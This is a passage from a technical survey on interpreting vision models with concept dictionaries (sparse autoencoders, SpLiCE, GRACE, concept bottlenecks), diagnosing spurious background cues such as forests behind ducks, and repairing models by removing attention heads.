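| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

As a first approximation, they take a score near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear in a rerun and the other half are new. An average of 0.5 could also come from many moderately similar pairs. Either way, an engineer who finds a "forest" feature in one Top-k dictionary cannot assume that a second run would produce it, even though both runs reconstruct the data equally well.

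Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, restricts where the directions may point. Each one has to be a weighted average of real representations. A weight for every token in ImageNet would be unmanageable, so the researchers first condense the data into 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C. The relaxed version also allows a small deviation Λ:

D = W C + Λ

Each row of W is non-negative and sums to 1, and δ limits the size of Λ. In the table, this dictionary explains as much variance as the Top-k SAE and is as stable as NMF.

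*Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on SAEs for language models, cites a separate study by the same researchers and attributes the gain in stability to a shared starting point, not to the constraint. The pseudocode in *Archetypal SAE* makes this plausible. It keeps C fixed, starts W as the identity matrix and starts Λ at zero, so two runs with the same cluster centres begin with the same dictionary whatever the seed. A fair test would recompute the centres for every run or give ordinary SAEs a shared start too. Without such a test, the score of 0.927 is weak evidence that the constraint leads independent runs to the same concepts.

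Another of their results is harder to explain by a shared start. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, trained dictionaries with one feature per object, and checked whether some feature was active exactly when a given object was present. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs reached 94.8% accuracy and Top-k SAEs 81.4%. The lower figure is poor, because with 20 objects a feature that never activates is right 80% of the time.

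Some features may also be less stable than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on language models contain a large set of features that recur across seeds and a smaller set that do not, and that longer training does not remove the unstable ones. The share of stable features fell sharply on a randomly initialised transformer. If vision models behave the same way, training several dictionaries and using only the features that recur would be a reasonable precaution for any type of SAE.

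### SpLiCE: a dictionary made of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) avoided the naming problem in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* by building the dictionary from text. They took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of web images, after removing near-duplicates and unsafe content.

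Like SITH, SpLiCE has to bridge the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors. It subtracts the average image vector from v and the average concept vector from every concept, then rescales everything to length 1. With the concepts as the columns of a matrix C, it solves

minimise ‖C w − v‖² + 2λ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_c), with every weight at least zero

The second term penalizes each unit of weight, so a concept is included only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. With λ around 0.2 to 0.3, most images need between 5 and 20 concepts. Adding the average image vector back and rescaling gives a reconstruction that can replace the original representation. Averaged over its images, ImageNet's "curly-coated retriever" class decomposes into "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

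The weights cannot be negative because "not a tiger" describes almost any picture. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstructions slightly but made the concepts match human captions less well.

The method assumes that CLIP combines concepts by addition. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and rebuilt the composite's vector as a weighted sum of the two originals' vectors. The best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the equal mixture that addition predicts. But the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual vectors was only 0.76, so addition is a rough approximation.

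SpLiCE's reconstructions keep much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, and more of it than reconstructions from random or learned dictionaries of the same size. On CelebA, accuracy fell from 98% to 97% for gender and from 91% to 88% for glasses. However, the reconstructions were often no closer to the original vectors, by cosine similarity, than those from a random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is non-semantic "noise", such as traces of lighting or camera angle, but at least some of it is meaningful. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words cannot describe, and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly.

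### GRACE: one network instead of one optimisation per image

SpLiCE solves a new optimisation problem for every picture. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, train a network once and then apply it to any image or video. Their method, GRACE, computes the weights in four steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between v and every concept in the vocabulary.
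2. Feed v to a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and multiply each similarity by its number. This gate is needed because synonyms all resemble the picture and would otherwise all count.
3. Turn the results into positive weights that sum to 1, using a softmax function.
4. Add up the weighted concept vectors and multiply the sum by a learned orthogonal matrix Q. Q rotates or reflects the text directions towards the image region without changing the angles between them.

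Text vectors cannot fully rebuild image vectors, so GRACE does not minimise ‖v − v̂‖². One part of its loss requires each reconstruction to be closer to its own original than to the other originals in the batch. Another requires the similarity between any two reconstructions to match the similarity between their originals. Two further terms favour weights concentrated on few concepts and similar weights for samples of the same category, so training needs category labels.

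Peirone and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/32. EXPLAIN-R, an earlier method, gets its evidence about concepts from an image-captioning model.

| Representation | Accuracy | Faithfulness to CLIP's own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 61.92% | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.91% | 51.33% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.77% | 50.19% |
| GRACE | 48.04% | 60.15% |

GRACE preserves CLIP's decisions best, though EXPLAIN-R is more accurate. The comparison between GRACE and SpLiCE reflects differences in both vocabulary and training, because SpLiCE used its LAION words, while GRACE used a vocabulary drawn from ImageNet captions and also trained on ImageNet. On datasets that GRACE did not train on, its accuracy was 62.67% for food, compared with CLIP's 80.88%, and 32.14% for flowers, compared with CLIP's 63.39%. The reconstruction therefore cannot replace v without a large loss of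 accuracy, at least on fine-grained tasks.

The softmax also gives every concept some weight, so a short list of concepts can leave out much of the total weight. In the video version, which has 2,139 concepts, the 50 largest weights made up 73% of the total.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model doesn't need to rebuild v at all. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for each named concept and predicts the class from the scores:

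s = sigmoid(W_c v + b_c)

class probabilities = softmax(W_y s + b_y)

In the original design, people label the training images with concepts as well as classes, and the loss adds the errors on both. Joint training fits the two stages together, while sequential training fits the concept stage first. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) lists several variants that avoid the concept labels. In the label-free version, a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP supplies their directions. The post-hoc version takes directions from an existing concept bank, and DN-CBM takes them from an SAE.

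Rocchi and colleagues treat a bottleneck as another kind of dictionary because the rows of W_c are concept directions and the scores cannot be negative. An SAE is trained to reconstruct as much of v as possible, whereas a bottleneck is trained to predict the labels and can discard any information that doesn't help. Some post-hoc models add a residual connection that carries the discarded information past the bottleneck, but then the named scores no longer account for the whole prediction.

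A bottleneck also replaces the original classifier. Akash and colleagues object that the model it explains is then no longer the one in use. This is acceptable to an engineer willing to deploy the new classifier, but the bottleneck's weights cannot explain why the old one classified the duck as a landbird.

### Learned features or chosen words

Learned dictionaries can contain concepts that nobody would have thought to list. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found a feature for the shadows of dogs and another that was active on barbers but not on their clients. However, most features match no existing word. Olson and colleagues looked for features whose active ImageNet classes made up nearly all of a category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. Across all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model, 479 of 491,520 SAE features qualified, or about one in a thousand.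 Only 6 of the same number of random vectors did, so the SAEs had found some real categories. The test ignores colours, textures and settings, so it undercounts the features that a person could name. The result still suggests that matching features to a word list automatically will leave most of them unnamed or wrongly named.

When a dictionary's words are chosen in advance, every entry has a name, but the name may not match what the model represents. In GRACE's decompositions of ImageNet, "casio g" is among the strongest concepts for digital watches, but also for cassette players, digital clocks and oscilloscopes. It was apparently the nearest entry for a digital display, much as "reeds" stood in for "forest" in the worked example.

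Repair depends heavily on how the engineer handles the part of v that the dictionary misses. An engineer who deletes "forest" from a SpLiCE list and passes on the reconstruction also loses everything the vocabulary could not express. Subtracting only the "forest" direction from the original v avoids that loss but leaves any trace of the forest that the direction did not capture. A learned dictionary usually has a smaller remainder, so this tradeoff is less severe if the engineer can find the right feature.

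### Hybrids: fixing some concepts and leaving others free

Concept-SAE, from Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, combines named concepts with learned ones. A vision-language model first labels each training image for the presence of every chosen concept, and a segmentation model marks its location. Training then has three stages. The first teaches an encoder to predict a presence score and a location mask for each concept from the vision model's internal features h. The second freezes that encoder and trains a decoder to rebuild as much of h as it can from the scores and masks alone. The third trains a small set of free features (36 in the experiments) on whatever is left, by minimising

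‖ĥ_concept + ĥ_free − h‖² + λ (sum of the sizes of the free activations)

where ĥ_concept is the part rebuilt from named concepts and ĥ_free is the free part.

Ding and colleagues tested localisation on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with portraits from CelebA. They used only facial concepts, so the named part should reconstruct the face better than the background. In the three layers they measured, the reconstruction error for the background was 1.40 to 1.47 times the error for the face. For a method that represents each concept by two learned vectors and does not supervise location, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.02. Supervising location helps keep the background out of the facial concepts, at least in the earlier layers of this network.

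The paper describes the named and free parts as orthogonal, but no term in the training losses enforces this. The separation relies on training the named part first. If the named "beard" token reconstructs a beard badly, the remainder still contains what the token missed, and the free features can learn it. Setting the named score to zero would then leave some beard information in the representation.

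Akash and colleagues make a different compromise in Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which fixes the concept names in advance and then learns their directions. For each class, a language model proposes 25 visible concepts. LAD draws a small red circle at each location in an image and uses CLIP to score how well the marked image matches each concept. It then uses these scores as the weights in an NMF and learns only the directions that best reconstruct the features of the classifier under study.

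On ImageNet with ResNet-34, another convolutional network, LAD's reconstructions led to the same predictions as the original features. Learning the weights as well, as in ordinary NMF, also preserved accuracy, but deleting the top-ranked concepts then affected the predictions much less. Fixing the weights therefore labels the concepts and also makes the top-ranked ones matter more to the predictions. However, it also builds CLIP's localisation errors into the dictionary, which matters when a ViT's concept maps point to the wrong part of the picture.

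### Checks before using a dictionary

The best way to measure fidelity is to replace v with its reconstruction and count how many of the model's predictions change. The choice of baseline can make the result look better than it is. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on a scale where replacing the layer's output with zeros scores 0%, yet the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. For a classifier, an average over all images may also be misleading, because a dictionary can reconstruct the representations of ducks in water well but do poorly on the few ducks in forests, where the classifier needs repair.

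Fidelity can be compared only between dictionaries with the same number of features and the same sparsity. As Gao and colleagues point out, an unlimited dictionary could give every vector its own entry and reconstruct each one perfectly with one active feature, without capturing any structure. Rocchi and colleagues compared Top-k SAEs with concept bottleneck models trained on the same vision models. Using more active features or a larger dictionary made the bottleneck's concepts easier to recover overall but spread them over more features. They found the best balance at about two features per dimension, far fewer than the 8 to 32 that Olson and colleagues tried. An engineer who wants to edit one feature therefore has reason to prefer the smaller dictionary.

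The stability of the feature an engineer intends to change matters more than the average stability of the dictionary. Training again with a new seed, and a new starting dictionary if the method uses a fixed one, will show whether that feature has a close counterpart in the second run. If it doesn't, the edit depends on a feature that the first run learned by chance.

A concept's name should be tested on images where the concept is inactive as well as those where it is active. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well because it covered all those cases, although it also covered many where the feature was inactive. Similarly, a vision-model feature that responds only to waves could be mislabeled "water".

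Rocchi and colleagues measured how much of a bottleneck's named directions an SAE could rebuild from its own, using an untrained SAE with random directions as a control. For a ViT on ImageNet, the trained SAE covered 1.3% and the untrained one 91.4%, because random directions spread out and can combine into almost any other direction. When they instead predicted the bottleneck's concept scores from the SAE's activations, the trained SAE explained 76% of the variance and the untrained one 20%. Comparing activations on real images was therefore far more informative than comparing directions.

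## Finding the concept behind a failure and confirming that it matters

A concept dictionary turns an image into a list of scores, but most of those scores have nothing to do with a given mistake. The duck in the forest may score on "duck", "forest", "feathers" and "dim light", and any of these could have moved the classifier towards "landbird". Diagnosis narrows the list in four steps:

1. Collect the model's errors for each class, using labelled images from outside the training set.
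2. Compare the concept scores of the errors with those of correctly classified images of the same class.
3. Rank the concepts, either by how much their scores differ or by how well a change in each would correct the errors.
4. Test the top suspects by changing them and checking whether the predictions change.

The comparison in step 2 usually turns up too many candidate concepts. If ducks in forests also sit in dimmer light than ducks on lakes, "dim light" and "forest" will both stand out among the errors, even if the classifier doesn't use brightness. The same steps work for units other than concepts, such as the attention heads that Locate-Then-Correct ranks.

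### Conceptual counterfactuals

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) gave an early version of this procedure in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. They start with a bank of concept directions c₁, …, c_m, each learned from example images with and without the concept. For a misclassified image with representation a, they look for the weights w that minimise

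loss(h(a + w₁c₁ + … + w_m c_m), correct class) + penalty on the size of the weights

where h is the rest of the model. The penalty keeps most weights near zero, and bounds keep each change within a realistic range. The concepts with large weights form the explanation. For the duck, a large negative weight on "forest" would mean that the model would have answered correctly if its representation had contained less forest.

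This approach both ranks the suspect concepts and gives them a first test, because each one comes with an edit that helps to correct the prediction. But it can only find the right concept if the bank contains it, and an edit can correct the mistake without explaining it. For example, adding more "duck" would also push the classifier towards "waterbird", even though the duck in the picture is already visible.

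### Gradient probes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, address both problems. They learn the concepts from the model's own activations, and they use two kinds of error to separate a spurious cue from genuine evidence for the class. Their method needs a finished classifier and a held-out set of images with class labels, but nobody has to label the backgrounds or know in advance what the bias might be. For each class, it works as follows:

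1. Gather the images that the classifier assigns to the class, rightly or wrongly. Cut them into patches, enlarge each patch to the normal input size, and record the model's activations just before its output layer.
2. Apply non-negative matrix factorisation to these activations to get a small set of concept directions. Many patches contain only background, which helps the background get a direction of its own.
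3. Collect the false negatives (for the waterbird class, waterbirds labelled "landbird") and the false positives (landbirds labelled "waterbird"). Compute each image's concept weights, none of which may be negative.
4. Move the image's activations a in the direction that most reduces the classification loss L, a′ = a − d∇L, where d is the step size. Set any negative values to zero and compute the concept weights again. The model itself doesn't change.
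5. Count a concept as active if its weight is above zero, and score concept k by

S_k = ½ [(share of false negatives with k active after the step − share before) + (share of false positives with k active before the step − share after)]

For the waterbird class, for example, the concept "water" gets a high score and "duck" a low one. When the image shows a duck in a forest, the step moves the activations towards "waterbird". This can switch on "water", which is absent, while "duck" is already active and stays active. When the image shows a sparrow in front of a lake, the step moves the activations away from "waterbird" and switches "water" off, but there are no duck features to remove.

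The scheme is simpler than it looks. In the image classifiers that Vitry and colleagues tested on birds and faces, little more than one linear layer follows the recorded activations. With two classes, the step then becomes

a′ = a + d(1 − p)(u_correct − u_other)

where p is the probability that the model gave the correct class and the two u vectors are the linear layer's weights for the classes. All false negatives of a class move in the same direction, only by different distances. The individual picture matters because it determines which concepts were active beforehand. A concept scores high if the classifier's weights favour it, it is usually missing from the false negatives, and it is usually present in the false positives.

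Some genuine features meet part of this description. Webbed feet, for instance, may be hidden in the pictures where the model misses a waterbird, so the step would switch them on. But sparrows have no webbed feet to switch off, and false negatives alone can raise the score to at most 0.5. Vitry and colleagues flag a concept as biased when its score is above 0.55, so both kinds of error must contribute.

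### What the probes found and missed

The researchers tested the method on three datasets in which a cue matched the class in 95% of the training images. They used a small fully connected network for Colored MNIST, where each handwritten digit usually has its own colour. The model was ResNet-18 for Waterbirds and ResNet-50 for CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. They trained each model ten times but did not test vision transformers, for which the method would need semi-NMF or a sparse autoencoder.

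On Waterbirds, the researchers measured how much of each concept's most activating patches was background. With patches 50 pixels wide and at least ten concepts per class, the factorisation reliably produced a concept that was almost entirely background. Concepts with bias scores above 0.55 averaged more than 80% background. However, the researchers chose that threshold from this relationship, and they needed the birds' outlines to measure it. CelebA is a fairer test because they reused the Waterbirds settings without adjusting them.

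They also checked whether the flagged concepts were active in the same test images as the known cue. The strength of association in this table runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged over the statistically significant cases:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged concepts per model | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Flagged concepts significantly associated with the cue | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Other concepts significantly associated with the cue | 79.0% | 76.8% |
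| Strength of association, flagged concepts | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Strength of association, other concepts | 0.154 | 0.124 |

More than three quarters of the other concepts also pass the significance test, so the hit rates of 97% are limited evidence. The strength of association is more informative. On Waterbirds, it is about two and a half times as high for flagged concepts as for the others, and an automatic labelling model described the flagged concepts' patches with words such as "bamboo", "wave" and "sea". On CelebA, the difference is small. The flagged concepts include lips, eyebrows, foreheads and dark backgrounds, and one flagged for the class "blond" shows long blond hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that this concept captures the length or shape of the hair, which correlates with gender, but it could also be ordinary evidence for the class.

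On Colored MNIST, the method never flagged a concept for the digit nine, whose colour was grey. It also missed the colour of the digit three when that digit had a different colour in the audit images than in the training images. On models trained with random colours, which had no colour bias, it falsely flagged between one and two concepts per model on average, and their association with colour was below 0.04. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would have removed these false alarms, because no concept in the unbiased models scored that high.

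As a test of the diagnosis, the researchers subtracted the flagged concepts from each image's activations and rescaled the result to its original length. As a control, they subtracted the same number of randomly chosen concepts. Worst-group accuracy changed as follows, with audit images that had the same bias as the training data:

| | Unchanged model | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
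|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The class accuracies help show whether the edit merely made the model favour one answer. On Waterbirds, accuracy on waterbirds rose from 69.1% to 77.6% and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. Given the standard sizes of the test groups, accuracy on landbirds must also have risen, from about 86% to 89%, so a general shift towards "waterbird" cannot explain the result. On CelebA, accuracy on blond people rose by five points while overall accuracy fell slightly, which implies a loss of about one point on everyone else. A general shift towards "blond" would produce much the same changes. The control is also weak on CelebA because its results varied widely between runs.

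On Colored MNIST, the flagged concepts did track colour, but removing them reduced performance on the worst group. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and digit shape share directions in this small network, so that removing one damages the other. A diagnosis can therefore be correct even when removing the flagged concepts doesn't repair the model.

### Audits that start from a class instead of its errors

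Gradient probes need errors, and there may be too few if the model is right on nearly all the available images because they contain the same spurious link as its training data. In that case, a person can audit the concepts the model associates with a class and decide which don't belong.

Peirone and colleagues used GRACE, their network for decomposing CLIP vectors into named concepts, to average the concept weights over all images of a class and list the top five. For "volcano", the list includes "chile" and "indonesia", and for "rickshaw" the strongest concept is "tokyo". Such lists are quick to produce and easy to read, and they suggest links between objects and places that an engineer might want to test. But Peirone and colleagues published lists for only six ImageNet classes and did not report how many of the suspicious concepts were real biases. Volcano pictures activate "chile", but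 CLIP may not need that concept to recognise a volcano, and the researchers say they have not established a causal link between their decompositions and the model's behaviour.

SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, adds an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the class. For each neuron, it finds the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant region, and averages their CLIP vectors. An engineer can then compare the average with text descriptions of valid concepts, such as "curved horns", and spurious ones, such as "palm tree". The contribution estimate comes from a separate technique, concept relevance propagation, which traces the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons.

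Dreyer and colleagues audited the class "ox" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Several relevant neurons matched none of their prepared descriptions, so they looked at the images that activated those neurons. They found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which all often appear in ImageNet's ox pictures, and added them to the list of spurious concepts. An audit that used only the prepared descriptions would have missed these concepts. The neuron for Indian people also contributed to the classes "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw".

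To test the effect of these cues, the researchers generated pictures that contained them but no ox. They then measured the AUC, which here is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen real ox photograph a higher "ox" score than a randomly chosen generated picture. With only a person, a palm tree or a cart in the picture, the AUC was above 0.98, so no single cue misled the model much. With all three, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half the pictures. Testing cues one at a time can therefore miss a bias that depends on a combination.

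The researchers extended the audit to 26 more ImageNet classes and found relevant neurons for spurious or background concepts in every one, including snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and dark skin for "steel drum". The evidence for these classes is the relevance score, which estimates a neuron's contribution without changing the model, so it doesn't establish that the model fails on all 26 classes when the cue is missing.

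Dreyer and colleagues' audit of a melanoma detector shows why the test matters. They had trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to detect melanoma in photographs of skin. It contained neurons for reddened skin and blue plasters, which contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", and others for rulers. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer, all labelled as spurious. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, but when they tinted clean images red, accuracy on non-melanoma images still dropped by more than 20%. The audit had identified a real cue but evidently not all the neurons that carried it, and only retraining made the network much less sensitive to redness.

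Neuron audits suit ViTs less well than ResNets. In the researchers' measurements, ViT neurons responded to more mixed sets of images, so a single text description fits each one poorly. Because the researchers could not use relevance propagation on ViTs, they had to crop the images with rough activation maps. They note that SemanticLens could work on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, but did not test this.

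### Removing patches from a vision transformer

An engineer can test a ViT for spurious cues by leaving out the tokens for part of an image, since a ViT accepts any number of tokens. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the engineer has to cover that part with grey or a blur, and the fill itself may change the model's output.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed each of an image's 196 patches in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. They call this fall the patch's influence. They then compared patches inside and outside the bounding box that human annotators had drawn around the object, using two ratios:

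A-TSI = average influence outside the box / average influence inside

M-TSI = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside

A value above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object. The experiment covered the ImageNet validation set, except for 11,221 images whose boxes filled nearly the whole picture. It compared three ViT-B/16 models, one trained on labels, one with DINO, and one as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in missing parts of images.

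| | 26,317 images that all three models got right | 12,458 images that at least one got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| M-TSI, trained on labels | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| M-TSI, DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| M-TSI, MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| A-TSI, trained on labels | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| A-TSI, DINO | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| A-TSI, MAE | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on the surroundings, which suggests that the training method matters even when the architecture is the same. Kang and colleagues also conclude that misclassified images generally show more spurious influence. M-TSI supports this, but only because of small objects, and A-TSI shows the opposite for two of the three models. In the model trained on labels, the M-TSI ratio for objects covering up to 40 patches was 0.88 when they were correctly classified and 1.63 when they were misclassified. For objects covering 121 to 160 patches, it was 0.51 and 0.39. A small box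 also leaves more patches outside, and the largest of many values tends to be higher than the largest of a few, so the ratio tends to be higher for small objects whatever the model relies on.

The results for misclassified images also need care because influence measures how much a patch helped the correct class. If a model labels a duck "landbird", the high-influence patches outside the box supported "waterbird", so they did not cause the mistake. To find the cause, an engineer would have to measure how much removing each patch lowers the probability of the wrong class.

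A high ratio can also occur when the model is not at fault. The classes with the highest M-TSI among correctly classified images included "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". Some of these objects cover a single patch, and the model may reasonably use the table or the players as well. In other images, the annotators had boxed only a few plants in a field of rapeseed. Replacing boxes with exact outlines usually changed the ratios by less than 0.05, so loose boxes are not the main problem. The method's more useful finds included watermarks, which are small and clearly localized.

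A model's reliance on a forest background is harder to detect by removing one token at a time. When trees fill a hundred patches, the other 99 still show a forest after one is removed, so each patch may have almost no influence even if the prediction depends on the background. Removing the whole background at once would be a better test for Waterbirds. Token removal also identifies only a location, so an engineer still has to work out what about that location mattered.

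### A concept can be active without being used

Ranking methods produce suspects, and a high activation is weak evidence against any of them. The sum that decides between CLIP's two labels makes it easy to see why. With w and l again as the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird", a concept with activation z_k and direction d_k contributes

z_k × (d_k · (w − l))

to that sum. These invented numbers describe the duck in the forest:

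| Concept | Activation | d · (w − l) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| feathers | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| duck | 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| forest | 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

The total is −0.02, so CLIP answers "landbird". "Feathers" is the most active concept, but both kinds of bird have them, and removing it changes nothing. Removing "forest" corrects the answer. This calculation isn't enough for a concept in an earlier layer. Removing such a concept also changes what later layers compute, so the engineer has to run the rest of the model.

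A decomposition isn't unique, so another dictionary might assign part of the −0.06 to "reeds". The correct name for an actual edit depends on which description is correct, though the model's output after the edit doesn't.

Removing a concept and adding it test different things. Removing "forest" from the pictures the model gets wrong tests whether the error depends on it, which is how Vitry and colleagues tested their flagged concepts. Adding the cue to pictures without the object, as Dreyer and colleagues did for the ox, tests whether the cue alone can produce the answer. A model may fail one test and pass the other. The melanoma network, for instance, still reacted to an added red tint after the researchers had removed the neurons labelled as spurious.

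Both tests need a control of similar size. Removing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by six points in the concept-circuit experiment, so an engineer who saw a similar gain after removing "forest" and skipped the control could easily have mistakenly attributed the gain to that particular concept.

Peirone and colleagues set the strongest concept in a video's decomposition to zero and measured how similar the video still was to another video. The similarity fell sharply for SpLiCE and only slightly for GRACE, which spreads its weights more evenly. Because this experiment edits the list of concepts and leaves the underlying model untouched, it shows how sensitive each decomposition is to losing its strongest concept, but not whether the model uses that concept.

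### What exactly did the edit remove?

Even if removing a feature named "forest" corrects the failing pictures, the name may be wrong, because the images that activate a feature most have more than one thing in common. Forest backgrounds are green, dark and full of vertical lines. If the feature encodes "green", deleting it could make the model worse at recognizing parrots.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, make the effect of an edit visible. They train a sparse autoencoder on a ViT's patch vectors, choose a feature, and multiply its activation by a factor γ:

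h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k d_k

Here h is the original patch vector. The edit adds only the difference due to the feature, so it doesn't introduce the autoencoder's other reconstruction errors. It applies to the patches that together hold at least 80% of the feature's total activation. A separately trained decoder turns the edited vectors back into a picture. If lowering γ thins out a bird's stripes and raising it packs them closer together, the feature concerns the density of the stripes and not just their presence, even though both properties highlight the same regions.

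The decoder works only from patches, so editing a feature of the class token (the image vector) takes a further step. Gu and colleagues use gradients to find which patch features most influence that feature, combine their directions, and edit the patches along the combined direction.

To measure whether the reconstructed pictures help, they gave a language model evidence about a feature and two new images, and asked which image activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. They tested 1,000 features on each dataset, including CUB, the source of the birds in Waterbirds. The results for DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, were:

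| Evidence | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 59.0% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activation | 64.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| Images with high and low activation | 70.3% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 71.4% | 76.2% |

On birds, the edited pictures raised the score by about one point. Ordinary images in which the feature is inactive raised it by six, and they need no decoder. On ImageNet, the edited pictures lowered the score for DINOv3 but slightly raised it for SigLIP 2. An engineer should therefore start with the inactive images and use reconstruction for the cases that remain ambiguous. The text descriptions did worst on CUB, which is a reason for caution about any method that passes on a feature as a short label.

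This test addresses what a feature means, not whether it drives a prediction. A convincing diagnosis needs evidence that the feature matches its name and that removing it corrects the model's predictions on the failing images.

### When the heatmap points to the wrong place

Engineers often identify a concept from a heatmap, which colours each image patch by the concept's activation there. On a ViT, these heatmaps can be badly misleading. Akash and colleagues applied their language-anchored decomposition, which had worked on convolutional networks, to ViT-B/16. The named concepts reconstructed the representation, but their heatmaps often highlighted the background instead of the part in the name.

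High fidelity does not prevent this error, because a reconstruction can match the original vectors closely even if attention has moved information about a beak into a token that began as a patch of sky. CLIP's localisation errors, which the method builds into its dictionary, may also have contributed.

Such a heatmap can mislead in two ways. If the "beak" concept is active on the trees, an engineer may conclude that the model uses the forest when it is using the beak. If a concept is active on the bird, the engineer may conclude that the model ignores the background, even though the bird's tokens by then also contain information about the trees. An audit that measures the share of activation outside the object would be subject to both errors.

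The 2025 paper *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* traces each feature's activation back to the input patches that caused it. In CLIP, those patches often differed from the ones where the feature was most active. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but turned out to depend on the eyes and nose as well. Inserting the traced patches into a picture activated the feature more effectively than inserting the patches with the highest activation.

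Kang and colleagues' token-removal test similarly avoids the problem by removing patches at the input, before attention mixes them. Another option is to use a model whose patch vectors stay closer to the content of their own patches. Because CLIP's patch vectors are not aligned with text, Peirone and colleagues retrained GRACE on TIPSv2, an encoder that does align them. On ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with outlined objects, it located concepts with an average precision of 0.482, which is still far from the maximum of 1 but better than the 0.399 of an earlier method based on a sparse autoencoder.

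For the duck in the forest, a heatmap can at most suggest where to intervene. If the heatmap for "forest" highlights the trees, the engineer can replace them with water and check whether the concept's activation falls and whether the label changes to "waterbird". If the label changes but the activation doesn't, the background matters, but the "forest" concept isn't causing the error.

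## Repairing a model by removing attention heads or weight directions

If the "forest" concept does cause an error, the most direct repair is to delete the part of the model that produces it. In a CLIP vision transformer, that part may be a whole attention head or a single channel inside a head's value-output matrix. Neither edit needs training, and both apply to every image, so nobody has to know in advance which images have a misleading background. But they also affect images whose background is helpful.

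### An illustrative example

Suppose that three heads account for the whole difference between CLIP's scores for "waterbird" and "landbird". Each head's contribution is again the dot product of its output with w − l, the difference between the two labels' text vectors. These invented numbers describe four pictures:

| Picture | Bird head | Background head | Colour head | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
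| Duck in a forest | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.02 | landbird (wrong) |
| Duck on a lake | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.08 | waterbird |
| Sparrow in a forest | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.09 | landbird |
| Sparrow on a lake | −0.02 | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.01 | waterbird (wrong) |

The background head's average contribution over the four pictures is −0.01. Putting that average in place of the head's real output gives:

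| Picture | Bird head | Background head | Colour head | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck, either background | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.03 | waterbird |
| Sparrow, either background | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 | landbird |

Both errors disappear. Substituting zero would also have corrected them here, giving totals of +0.04 and −0.03. Substituting an average taken only over forest pictures would not have corrected both, because that average is −0.06 and leaves the duck in the forest with a total of −0.02.

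The edit can also cause errors. The duck on the lake keeps its label, but its total falls from +0.08 to +0.03. If reeds hid most of the duck and the bird head contributed only +0.01, the total would be +0.04 before the edit, which is correct because of the lake, and −0.01 after it, which is wrong. Removing a background head should therefore help where bird and background disagree and do some harm where they agree.

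### The original TextSpan repair

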